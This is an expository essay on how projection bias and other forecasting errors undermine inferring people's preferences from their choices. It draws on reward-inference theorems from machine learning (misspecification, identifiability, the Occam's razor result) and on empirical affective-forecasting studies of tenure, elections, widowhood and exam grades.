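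Suppose a tent lasts for 50 days of use. A day's use is worth $3 to the buyer when she is keen on camping and $1 when she isn't, and she is keen half the time. The average is $2, so the tent is worth $100 to her. With α = 0.4, she values it at $120 on a keen day and $80 on any other day.

Suppose she visits the shop only once. At a price of $110 she shouldn't buy the tent, but there is a 50% chance that she will be keen that day and buy it. At $90 she should buy it, but there is the same chance that she won't be keen and won't buy it.

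If she can come back, the symmetry disappears, because she can't undo the purchase if she buys the tent for $110, but she can return another day if she leaves without buying it for $90. Over five visits, she has a 97% chance of being keen at least once, so she will almost certainly buy the tent at either price. A buyer without the bias would buy the $90 tent on her first visit and never buy the $110 one.

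An analyst who sees only the sales will find that nearly all shoppers like her eventually buy the tent at any price up to $120, and will conclude that it is worth $120 to them. But $120 is what she thinks the tent is worth on the day she values it most. An analyst who also recorded the visits when she bought nothing would see that at $110 she buys on only half of her visits. This would show that her valuation depends on the day, though not that her forecasts were wrong.

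Sellers have a reason to make the problem worse. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that sales hype, enticing displays, mood-inducing music and one-click shopping can all work by getting people to buy while their enthusiasm is high. If so, purchase records partly measure how well sellers created temporary enthusiasm.

Cooling-off laws let people cancel certain purchases within a few days. But Loewenstein and colleagues also report that people tend to become attached to things once they own them and don't fully foresee this. Someone who buys the tent thinking she can always return it may therefore keep it, and the analyst will see a purchase that she could have reversed but didn't.

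Someone who feels keen to exercise one day can buy a health club membership for a whole year. In a study of three New England clubs that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, Della Vigna and Malmendier found that members on a flat monthly fee paid $17 per visit and those on a yearly fee paid $15, although both could have paid $10 per visit instead. An analyst who took these choices at face value would overestimate how much members valued a visit or the convenience of membership. Della Vigna and Malmendier attribute the overpayment to weak self-control, with people signing up to commit themselves to exercise and then not going. Loewenstein and colleagues offer projection bias as an additional explanation, but concede that it probably doesn't explain why members are slow to cancel.

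The bias can also lead people to buy too little. If someone's enjoyment of a good grows as she gets used to it, she will undervalue it in the shop and may never buy it. A seller can respond by offering a free trial. Without one, sales records will make such goods look less valuable than they are.

### Does a small modelling error stay small?

In each of these examples, the analyst used a slightly wrong model of choice and could infer the wrong ranking. Machine learning researchers have asked whether, in general, a nearly correct model of behaviour leads to a nearly correct inferred reward function.

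Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. They compare a person's actual behaviour with the behaviour the learner assumes, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The learner picks the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most likely. They describe each reward function by a list of numbers and measure the learner's error as the squared distance between the inferred numbers and the true ones. They also assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best.

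One pessimistic theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions and any assumed model of behaviour, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model and for whom every observed action was the most likely one. Yet the learner's estimate of that person's reward function has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

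Hong and colleagues prove this by constructing a person who behaves oddly only at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe. She might be very likely to press the pedal 31.7% of the way down and very unlikely to press it 31.8%. They think such people are unlikely to exist. A hungry diner isn't one, because her error comes from her hunger and doesn't depend on which of her orders an analyst recorded.

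Their optimistic theorem rules out such people by requiring "strong log-concavity". Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as some reward increases, it must not become more attractive again as that reward increases further. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make her switch to vanilla. Under this condition, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average difference between real and assumed behaviour, so the maximum possible error falls steadily as the model improves. Hong and colleagues admit that the condition can fail even in simple cases, and give a navigation problem as an example.

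The choice between meals A and B meets the condition, as long as the learner treats the present gap as known and the possible future gaps have limits. But the guarantee is weak in this case because the modelling error is large. The learner's model predicts that someone with the person's true tastes would choose A 27% of the time, but she chooses it 55% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a large mistake about her tastes, including one that reverses the ranking.

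Hong and colleagues also simulated people who moved around a grid towards a distant goal and could stop early at a waypoint worth 1. Thirty per cent of their moves went in an unintended direction and could land them in lava. They underestimated this risk, so they set out for the goal even when the waypoint was the better choice. The learner had to infer the goal's value, and it assumed that they knew the risk. The error in its estimate grew with their misjudgement, but without sudden jumps. The researchers found the same pattern for simulated people who gave too little weight to the future, and for simulated pilots in the game Lunar Lander who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

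The researchers then collected Lunar Lander flights from ten real people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these flights. As they gradually moved the learner's assumed model from near-perfect flying towards the imitation, the inferred location of the landing pad became more accurate.

This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the model by mixing in the behaviour it was supposed to explain. An analyst who improves a model of diners by reading about the psychology of hunger can't be sure that each change brings the model closer to the truth. The pilots' errors were also about physics rather than what they would enjoy, and the learner had to infer only one number.

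### The case for pessimism

Skalse and Abate ask a stricter question in their first paper on misspecification: exactly which differences between real and assumed behaviour can a learner with unlimited data tolerate? The weaker of their two standards of success requires the inferred reward function to lead to the same best behaviour as the true one, while the stronger requires it to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

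They prove that a learner using the logit model meets the weaker standard exactly when the person chooses the best option more often than any other. In the example of the two meals, the person picks B more often when α is below one third, so the learner correctly identifies B as the best meal. When α is above one third, she picks A more often and the learner fails. The learner also fails for the woman choosing a house, because she moves 62% of the time even though staying is better for her.

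Under the stronger standard, the logit model tolerates only one kind of error, a wrong value of β. Exaggerating all feelings equally is an error of this kind, but most other forecast errors aren't, even if they leave the best option ranked first. For example, a diner who likes fruit best, then cheese, then cake may overestimate cake just enough to put it second. The learner will correctly recommend fruit, but will recommend cake instead of cheese when the fruit runs out.

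The two researchers also prove that the usual models can't guarantee either standard if the learner is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes or how much the person discounts the future. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that even a slight mistake of either kind can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function, contrary to their earlier suspicion. Their measure of distance between reward functions runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when both rank all behaviour identically. However small the learner's mistake, they find cases in which the inferred reward function is at least 0.5 away from the true one, which they regard as very far.

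An example shows how a tiny error can do this. Suppose a restaurant's soufflé rises half the time, and a learner is estimating how much a customer enjoys it. The learner could add 1,000 to her enjoyment of a risen soufflé and subtract 1,000 from her enjoyment of a collapsed one without changing its predictions of her orders, because the two changes cancel on average. But if the soufflé really rises 50.1% of the time, the changes add 2 to the average value of ordering it, which is enough to reverse most of the rankings discussed so far.

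A sensible designer would rule out any reward function in which a person's enjoyment of a soufflé swings by 2,000. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the reward functions under consideration could avoid some of their negative results, but they warn that this isn't straightforward, because the designer could accidentally exclude the true one. Their theorems show that a bad inference is possible but don't estimate how often one would happen, and the paper reports no experiments on people.

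They also object to the optimistic results. They point out that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour equally well, so the assumption of a single best fit rarely holds, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity is typical. They further object to measuring the error by the distance between reward functions written as lists of numbers. Multiplying a reward function by a million moves it far from the original without changing any ranking, while a reward function with very small numbers is close to its opposite even though the two produce reversed rankings.

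The choice of distance explains part of the disagreement. If one person chooses A 50.1% of the time and another chooses it 49.9% of the time, their behaviour is almost the same, but the first likes A slightly better and the second likes B slightly better. Skalse and Abate's distance treats these as opposite reward functions, so a tiny error in the observed behaviour becomes a very large error in the inferred reward. By Hong and colleagues' measure, the error in the inferred reward is also tiny. Their measure seems more reasonable if the system will only ever choose between A and B for these people, since neither person cares much which she gets. In the earlier example, where B was better by 1 and the learner preferred A by 0.2, the mistake is serious by either measure.

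### Which results apply to forecasts

Most of these theorems are about mistaken beliefs and impatience rather than mispredicted enjoyment. But projection bias is much the same as misjudging one's future state, and the two are exactly equivalent for a choice with a single later outcome. A person with α = 0.4 behaves as if she understood her tastes perfectly but believed she had a 40% chance of still being hungry when the food came. Her expected gap between A and B is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = +0.2, as before.

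A learner that assumes she knows she will be full is therefore wrong about the outcomes she expects, so the results on mistaken beliefs about outcomes apply. Hong and colleagues show that the difference between real and assumed behaviour is at most proportional to the error in these beliefs, so under their conditions a weak projection bias does limited damage. This bound can be loose when people look far ahead. If they discount each later step by 10%, the bound contains a factor of 100. Skalse and Abate's theorem on outcomes also applies, so there is no general guarantee without restrictions on the reward function.

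The equivalence is less exact for a series of choices. A person with projection bias makes a new forecast from each new state, so her implied belief keeps changing. Before lunch she acts as if she might stay hungry, and after lunch as if she might stay full. Hong and colleagues' result assumes that she holds a single mistaken belief throughout.

Unequal exaggeration doesn't fit this pattern, because the woman choosing a house is wrong only about how outcomes will feel. She behaves exactly like someone with accurate forecasts and a different reward function, in which the house is worth 2. The most useful result for her case is the condition that people must choose the best option more often than any other.

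Recent papers haven't settled the disagreement. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups as evidence that inferring rewards from behaviour can be very brittle. By contrast, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, but better models reduced them.

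Two of the newer papers deal with learning from comparisons or ratings, though neither tests mispredicted enjoyment. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers feedback that is misleading in some fraction of cases, and proves that a learner with a limited number of questions can't reliably tell apart two possible worlds that differ only in those cases. The loss depends on how common the misleading cases are and how much is at stake in them. The result concerns a constructed pair of worlds, and the paper also identifies extra information that would remove the limit. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for situations that can't be fully observed. It proves that the bias caused by errors in beliefs about those situations shrinks roughly with the square root of the errors, so cutting the errors to a quarter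 would roughly halve the bias.

The most directly relevant new result, from the 2026 paper on transferable rewards, allows the expert to be mistaken, provided that a reward function close to the true one would explain her behaviour. The learned reward function then works about as well in new environments as the expert would, apart from ordinary estimation error. In a single choice, a forecast error meets this condition if it is small for every option, because the person then acts on predicted utilities close to the true ones. A system trained on the diner's orders could then order for her at a new restaurant about as well as she would, provided it chose with as much randomness as she does, but it would also repeat her mistake of ordering too much dessert.

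## What choices alone cannot settle

Suppose an analyst suspects that the hungry person choosing between meals A and B has projection bias, and wants to correct for it. She picked A 55% of the time, which the logit formula turns into a predicted gap of 0.2 in favour of A. The analyst also knows that A beats B by 2 while she is hungry, perhaps from meals that she ate as soon as she ordered them. But the analyst doesn't know the strength of her bias, α, or the gap she will experience after her snack. If g stands for that gap, the projection-bias formula becomes:

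0.2 = (1 − α) × g + α × 2

Solving for g gives:

g = (0.2 − 2α) / (1 − α)

This is one equation with two unknowns. Any α from 0 up to just below 1 comes with a value of g that fits her choices perfectly. Here are four of them:

| Strength of bias (α) | Experienced gap, A minus B (g) | Better meal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | A |
| 0.2 | −0.25 | B |
| 0.4 | −1 | B |
| 0.5 | −1.6 | B |

In every row she picks A 55% of the time. The better meal changes at α = 0.1, so even a weak bias can make A the wrong recommendation.

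Economists call this a problem of identification, which means asking whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a model of how people compare options as identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of comparisons would contain enough information to recover a reward function equivalent to the true one. If the analyst knew that α was 0.4, unlimited choices would fix the predicted gap at 0.2, and the formula would give −1. If α is unknown, unlimited choices would not rule out any row of the table.

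### Separating values from decision procedures

Taking α = 0 gives the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity is a poor guide here. They consider a much wider range of possible errors than projection bias.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases, including any errors in her forecasts. The paper assumes that the analyst already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her would reveal nothing new. The remaining task is to split her behaviour into a reward function and a planner.

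Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line. For every reward function, there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. The diner may love dessert, hate it or be indifferent to it, provided that her planner orders dessert in every case.

This can do harm because a machine has no way of acting that is tolerable under all these reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, under some reward function it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

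Researchers usually get around theorems of this kind by favouring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

A program that contains a planner and a reward function can generate the person's behaviour by running the planner on the reward function, which takes only a few extra symbols. So no planner and reward function that together fit her behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

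But some absurd pairs are almost that simple. The diner might value nothing and follow a script that lists her orders. She might instead get one point for ordering whatever the script lists, and always choose the option with the most points. Or she might lose a point for each order on the script, and always choose the option with the fewest points. Anyone who has a program for her behaviour can build any of these from it with very little extra code.

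The diner's choices also cannot distinguish a sensible account of her values and biases from one that reverses every value and has her planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it is given. The two reversals cancel, so both accounts predict exactly the same orders, and they are about equally long. But a machine that maximised the reversed reward function would serve her whatever she likes least.

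In the last step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible pair has to contain the size of every bias. In one experiment they mention, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much those people would pay for goods. This effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair would have to include the size of that difference. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which behaviour is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Nobody has found a simple way to infer values from behaviour, although people have been trying for a very long time.

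### How much the argument proves

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If the human brain produces behaviour by pursuing goals with biased forecasts, then describing those goals and biases may be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because each of them has to contain some program for the behaviour. The complexity of human biases doesn't support the conjecture, since any program for the behaviour must reproduce their effects too.

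A similar argument would be a problem for physics. One could describe the universe as an empty beginning plus a law that lists everything that happens afterwards. Physicists haven't found all the true laws either, but few people conclude that they should stop preferring simple theories.

But physicists use a whole theory to make predictions, so two minus signs that cancel do no damage. A machine that learns values keeps the reward function and discards the planner, which leaves it with only one of the minus signs. It also matters whether the brain's shortest description divides into values and procedure, which is not guaranteed.

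Two explanations can be about equally simple without being equally likely. If each extra binary digit halves an explanation's prior probability, an explanation that is ten digits longer is about a thousand times less likely. But the difference in length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest, so they have to restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages. They also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and find that the absurd pairs still do well.

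People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and think a machine would need some of them too, because it couldn't derive them from behaviour alone.

Evidence about how a person decides might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand against Bob and has to call or fold. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites here, but either would explain her call. If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code to see whether she was estimating the odds from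 the cards or from Bob's behaviour. A human brain has no labelled variables, and even in a program one would have to be sure that a variable labelled "cards" stood for the cards.

For forecasts of enjoyment, the theorem overstates the problem in one respect. It allows for a diner who always orders what she hates, whom an analyst who knows anything about diners can dismiss. If the analyst assumes that people choose what they expect to enjoy and that their only error is projection bias, all the absurd pairs are ruled out. But the table at the start already relies on both assumptions, and one unknown number can still reverse the ranking.

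### Rational people pose a problem too

An analyst who sets α to 0 still has to make untestable assumptions. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that even if people always choose what is best for them, an economist with unlimited data on their choices can't tell which situations make them better off without making an assumption that no choice could test.

When a person chooses, she compares the options on one menu, not one menu with another, yet her happiness may depend on what else she could have had. In a deliberately extreme example from Kőszegi and Rabin, a person is happiest if a painful death is her only option, less happy eating cake when she could have died, and least happy choosing death when she could have had cake. She always chooses the cake, as everyone else does, but the policy that maximised her happiness would leave her no option but death.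 Letting her choose between menus doesn't help, because she would then have a way to avoid death, and she is happiest without one. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that any record of choices is compatible with any situation being the one that makes a person happiest.

Nobody believes this about death, and economists rule it out by assuming that an outcome is equally good for a person whatever else was available. Kőszegi and Rabin think this assumption is reasonable in many cases, and they don't want economists to throw out the results that rely on it. But they describe cases in which it is doubtful. Someone might be happier if she had no way of learning when she will die, yet look it up if she could. In experiments, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. They may still hate getting less than the stranger, but choose it because they would feel worse about hurting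 the stranger to avoid it.

In one of Kőszegi and Rabin's examples, people who move to a wealthier neighbourhood may become less happy because their new neighbours have more than they do. Perhaps they mistakenly expected to keep comparing themselves with their old neighbours. Or perhaps they foresaw the envy, but would have been even more bothered by letting it decide where they lived. Their move fits both explanations. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that for any theory in which people make mistakes, there is another in which people are fully rational, behave the same way and are happy in the same situations.

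They conclude that economists should measure happiness as well as choices. Such measurements can show whether a situation is good for people even if it is unclear whether anyone made a mistake. They cite a study by Gruber and Mullainathan, who used statistics to identify likely smokers and found that these people were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes. Such evidence is useful to someone setting the tax, whether or not smokers mispredict their enjoyment. It is less useful for deciding what an app should offer one particular diner, because that requires knowing which of her choices to trust.

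### Measuring expectations directly

Economists had met a similar problem with beliefs about facts. Manski (2004) observes in *Measuring Expectations* that a person's choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people hold particular expectations. Manski would rather ask people to state their expectations as probabilities, and use the answers to test those assumptions or do without them.

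Suppose a student decides not to go to university. She may doubt that a degree would raise her earnings, or she may expect it to raise them a lot and not care much about money. An interviewer could ask her how likely she would be to earn more than $60,000 with a degree, and how likely without one. If she gives the same answer to both questions, her decision is no evidence that she cares little about money.

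This solution works well when people may be wrong about the world, but it needs care when they may be wrong about their own enjoyment. A person with projection bias behaves as if she might still be hungry when the food comes, but she may correctly tell an interviewer that she will be full. An analyst who put that answer into the model would treat her forecasts as accurate and wrongly conclude that A is better by 0.2.

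The interviewer could instead ask how much she expects to enjoy each meal. If she says she expects to enjoy A slightly more, that suggests she chose according to her forecast. But her answers don't narrow down α, since every row of the table has the same forecast. To find the error, the analyst also needs to know how much she enjoys the meals when she eats them.

### Refusing an anaesthetic and then asking for one

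Even when someone has clearly made a mistake, the correction can depend on which mistake it was. Köszegi and Rabin give the example of a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic, and would choose that now if she could. During labour, she asks for one.

If she has projection bias, she underestimated the pain when she planned to do without the drug, because she wasn't feeling it yet. Her later choice is then the better guide to what is good for her. If she has weak self-control, she may have known how much it would hurt and still wanted to do without the drug, but been unable to carry out her plan once she was in pain. Her earlier choice is then the better guide, and the best policy would be to hold her to it.

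The two explanations can predict exactly the same choices, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that giving birth without the drug is worth 6 to her, mainly because of how she will feel about it later. In the projection-bias version, pain relief is worth 10 to her during labour and nothing while she is free of pain. With α = 0.5, she predicts that it will be worth 5, so she plans to refuse it. In labour she values it at 10 and asks for it, which leaves her better off by 4.

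In the self-control version, pain relief is worth only 5, and she predicts this correctly. But she gives double weight to anything immediate, and doesn't foresee that she will. Before labour, she compares 5 with 6 and plans to refuse relief. During labour, she acts as if it were worth 10 and asks for it, which leaves her worse off by 1.

In both versions, the gap is 1 in favour of refusing the drug before labour and 4 in favour of taking it during labour. Under the logit formula, 73% of women like her would plan to refuse the drug and 98% would ask for it in labour, whichever version was true. A hospital could therefore record both choices for thousands of women without learning which choice to respect.

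Köszegi and Rabin take this problem seriously but don't think it is hopeless, because economists can look for situations in which the two theories predict different choices. For example, a midwife could ask the woman during a contraction whether she wants the drug in an hour. If she has projection bias, her current pain makes her value later relief at 10, so she says yes. If she has weak self-control, she values relief at 5 because it isn't immediate, so she says no. The test would be less clear if she had both problems, or if an hour still counted as immediate for her.

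Asking her a month after the birth might not settle the matter, because she would again be judging the pain without feeling it. If she says she should have refused, she may be repeating her original mistake.

### Settling for a range

Analysts who can't justify a single value of α may still be able to justify limits on it. They can then report every answer that fits both the data and the assumptions they are willing to defend, an approach economists call partial identification.

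If other evidence suggests that α is between 0.2 and 0.5, the formula gives meal B an advantage of between 0.25 and 1.6. B is better throughout this wide range, so the analyst knows which meal to serve. If α could be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, either meal might be better. But serving A could leave her worse off by as much as 1.6, compared with at most 0.2 for serving B, so a cautious analyst would still serve B.

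Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks when researchers can detect systematic prediction mistakes by people such as doctors, judges and managers. In a 2022 draft, he explains that this is difficult because researchers don't know what these people want or what information they have. He sets out conditions under which researchers can still detect such mistakes, and derives a statistical test that is valid under those conditions.

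A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a range can reveal a mistake. A judge releases defendants before trial if she thinks their risk of failing to return to court is below some limit. Of the younger defendants she releases, 45% fail to return. She detains 40 out of every 100 older defendants, and nobody can observe whether those 40 would have returned.

Suppose that courts assign cases at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 out of every 100 older defendants, of whom 9 fail to return. Anywhere from none to all of the other 10 might also have failed to return, so between 9 and 19 out of every 100 older defendants would fail to return if all were released. A stricter judge releases 60 out of every 100, of whom 4 fail to return. Between 5 and 15 of the 40 she detains would therefore fail to return if released, a risk of between 12.5% and 37.5%.

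If her predictions were accurate, the defendants she released would have an average risk no higher than her limit, and those she detained would average no lower than it. But the younger defendants she released had a risk of 45%, and the older ones she detained had a risk of at most 37.5%. Her limit would have to be at least 45% and at most 37.5%, which is impossible, so she has misjudged at least one defendant's risk. The researcher can conclude this without knowing her limit or what she noticed about each defendant.

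It does require her to apply the same limit to everyone. If she minds more when an older defendant fails to return, she may have predicted every risk correctly. If only 30% of the younger defendants had failed to return, the range would be too wide to show whether she had made a mistake.

Applying this to enjoyment is harder. A court records who returned, but a restaurant doesn't record how much its customers enjoyed their food, and it couldn't record their enjoyment of meals they didn't order.

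### Breaking the tie

The analyst needs only one more reliable fact about the two meals to choose between the rows of the table. If the person eats both after a snack and rates B higher by 1, then g is −1 and α must be 0.4. This assumes that one point on her rating scale equals one point in the logit formula, which the analyst would have to check.

The fact could also come from another choice. If she chooses between the meals after the snack and just before she eats, she hardly needs to forecast anything, so her choices reveal g directly. Köszegi and Rabin build a method on such choices. The analyst could also observe her in several states and estimate her tastes and bias together, assuming α is the same in every state.

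Other assumptions concern how people decide. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) considers two for a system that has to learn a person's planner as well as her reward function. One is that she is close to optimal, so the system starts from a perfect planner and adjusts it to fit her behaviour. For the two meals, this would be a bad way to break the tie, because a perfect planner has α = 0, which already fits her choices. The system would therefore leave the planner unchanged and keep recommending A.

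The alternative is to let the system first observe her in tasks where it already knows the rewards, learn how she decides, and use that to infer her rewards in other tasks. For example, it could measure her projection bias for snacks she has rated and apply the result to meals she hasn't. That would work only if she mispredicts both to the same degree, and Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that people are equally bad at predicting all their tastes.

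## Measuring the error by comparing forecasts with later experience

The most direct way to measure a person's forecast error is to record her forecast and compare it with her later experience. An interviewer asks the hungry person how much she expects to enjoy meals A and B after her snack, on a scale from 0 to 10. She eats one meal that evening and the other the next, and each time the interviewer asks how much she is enjoying it. Suppose that over several rounds her forecasts average 6.4 for A and 6 for B, and her ratings while eating average 4 for A and 6 for B. She expected to enjoy A slightly more than B but enjoyed it much less. Her forecast error is +2.4 for A and zero for B.

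Letting her eat only the meal she picks would be easier, but it would leave no rating for the other meal, and the error for the one she picked would tend to look too large. Suppose she would rate either of two holidays a 6, and her forecast for each is independently equally likely to be 7 or 5. She takes whichever has the higher forecast. Three times in four, at least one forecast is 7, so the holiday she takes is a point worse than she predicted. One time in four, both forecasts are 5, and the holiday is a point better than she predicted. Her average error for the holidays she takes is +0.5, although her forecasts are right on average.

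Researchers can avoid this by having people try every option or by studying outcomes that people don't choose. Psychologists call predictions of feelings affective forecasts, and several of their best-known studies concern unchosen outcomes.

### Different people or the same people

In one study in *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998), 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas predicted how happy they would be if they got tenure and if they didn't, on a scale from 1 to 7. For the first five years after the decision, they expected an average of 5.90 with tenure and 3.42 without it. Former assistant professors whose decisions were at most five years old reported an average of 5.24 if they had got tenure and 4.71 if they hadn't. The forecasters therefore expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points, while the two groups of former assistant professors differed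 by about 0.5.

These figures come from different people, only seven of whom had recently been denied tenure. Gilbert and colleagues note that the professors who most dreaded being denied tenure may have worked hardest to get it, which would leave mostly people who never cared much in the group that was denied. Their study of students' break-ups has a similar problem. Students who had never been through a break-up predicted that their happiness would be 3.89 two months after one, while students who had recently been through one reported 5.42. But the first group may have imagined a partner leaving them, whereas some of the second group had ended the relationship themselves.

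Another study followed the same people over time. An experimenter asked 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas how happy they would be a month after their candidate won or lost. A month later she reached 25 of them by telephone. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had predicted an average happiness of 4.07 but reported 5.33. Supporters of the winner, George Bush, had predicted 4.90 and reported 4.40, but that difference could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

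Gilbert and colleagues attribute part of the losers' error to what they call immune neglect. People talk themselves out of disappointment without noticing, so they don't expect to recover that way. Richards's supporters came to think better of Bush within a month, which they hadn't predicted. If this explanation is right, people should overestimate the effects of bad outcomes more than those of good ones, and the errors won't cancel when someone weighs a likely gain against a possible loss.

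Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel (2001) asked people waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life a year later, both with a transplant and without one. After a year, the patients reported their actual quality of life. Those who had received a kidney had predicted a better quality of life than they reported, and those still waiting had predicted a worse one. Both errors led patients to overestimate how much a transplant would improve their quality of life. That doesn't make it a mistake to want one, since patients also hope that a transplant will help them live longer.

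This is much better evidence than a comparison between patients and everyone else. In one often-cited comparison, people who weren't on dialysis rated life on dialysis at 0.39, on a scale where 1 is full health, and dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. The gap of 0.17 may be a forecast error, but the two groups may also differ in age or temperament, or picture different things by "dialysis".

### Life events in a German survey

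The largest comparison of people's forecasts with their own later experience uses the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people every year. Respondents rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and between 1991 and 2004 they also predicted how satisfied they would be in five years. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) compared the predictions people made at their first interview after a major event with their satisfaction five years later.

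They measured every change against the same person's level more than three years before the event, so that lifelong optimists and pessimists wouldn't distort the result. The table gives the average changes they found, with small differences due to rounding.

| Event | Change in the first year | Change expected after five years | Actual change after five years | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
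| Widowhood | −1.241 | −0.617 | +0.017 | −0.634 |
| Unemployment | −0.818 | −0.375 | −0.161 | −0.214 |
| Disability | −0.648 | −0.491 | −0.291 | −0.200 |
| Marriage | +0.345 | +0.202 | +0.069 | +0.134 |
| Separation | −0.598 | +0.045 | −0.001 | +0.046 |

People who had just lost a spouse expected to recover about half of the satisfaction they had lost, but they recovered all of it. Newlyweds expected to keep more of their extra satisfaction than they did. People who had just separated forecast their recovery almost perfectly, though the estimate is imprecise. The error for marriage is also uncertain. It falls to about a third of its size when Odermatt and Stutzer include only people with both a prediction and an outcome on record, while the errors for widowhood and unemployment stay about the same.

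Some of these people may have mispredicted their circumstances rather than their feelings. A widow may have expected never to find another partner, and then found one. To check this, Odermatt and Stutzer looked separately at people who were still widowed after five years. These people can't have been too pessimistic about finding a partner, because they didn't find one, yet their error was −0.627, almost the same as before. People who stayed unemployed were, if anything, too optimistic, although there were few of them. So the error after job loss may come largely from misjudging the chances of finding work, and better information about the labour market might correct it.

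Even data this good are hard to use for inferring what people value from their choices. Widowhood is not a choice, and although marriage is, the newlyweds made their predictions after the wedding, when they were already happier than usual. They may have expected something different when they decided to marry.

### Does the wording create the error?

The way a typical forecasting study asks its questions could produce an error by itself. The researcher asks people to imagine an event, such as a lost election, and predict how happy they will be "in general" some days later. When the time comes, the researcher asks how happy they are in general and doesn't mention the election. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that people understand the first question as being about the election and the second as being about their lives.

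They tested this on 394 students with a clear preference in the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, some students predicted how happy they would be in general if Barack Obama won, and others predicted how happy they would be about his winning. The wording made almost no difference. On a scale from 1 to 9, Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 for their general happiness and 7.50 for their happiness about the result, while John McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

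The size of the error depended heavily on the wording of the question asked after the election. When the question was about life in general, both groups had overestimated the effect of the result. When it was about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than predicted. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.30 with the general question and 0.89 with the specific one, although part of the 0.89 reflects only that Obama's supporters were pleased and McCain's weren't.

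In a follow-up, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had understood the general forecasting question. At least three quarters said they thought it was about the event.

Another of their studies used a psychology exam. Most of the 181 students got a lower grade than they had expected. Those who had answered the usual question predicted a general happiness of 4.42 after such a grade and later reported 6.36, an error of about 1.9 points. The others first answered questions about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it clear that the general question didn't mean their feelings about the grade. They predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error of about 0.6. When these students predicted and reported how they felt about the grade itself, there was no reliable error.

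Clearer wording removed about two thirds of the error, but reduced misunderstanding may not fully explain the improvement. In a further study of exam forecasts, the two extra questions raised predicted happiness after a bad grade from 3.48 to 4.94. Levine and colleagues estimate that only 0.14 points of this increase came from fewer students misreading the question. That estimate relies on the students' own accounts, which are a rough measure. But being asked whether a grade will affect their overall mood could also make students reconsider their forecasts, which would improve them for a different reason.

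They also combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. They divided each error by the typical spread in people's ratings to get a measure called g, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. People overestimated by 0.80 when researchers asked about their feelings in general after a delay, and by 0.16 when researchers asked the general question immediately after the event. When the questions were about the event itself, the error was 0.37 after a delay and −0.01 immediately. The last three figures were not statistically different from zero.

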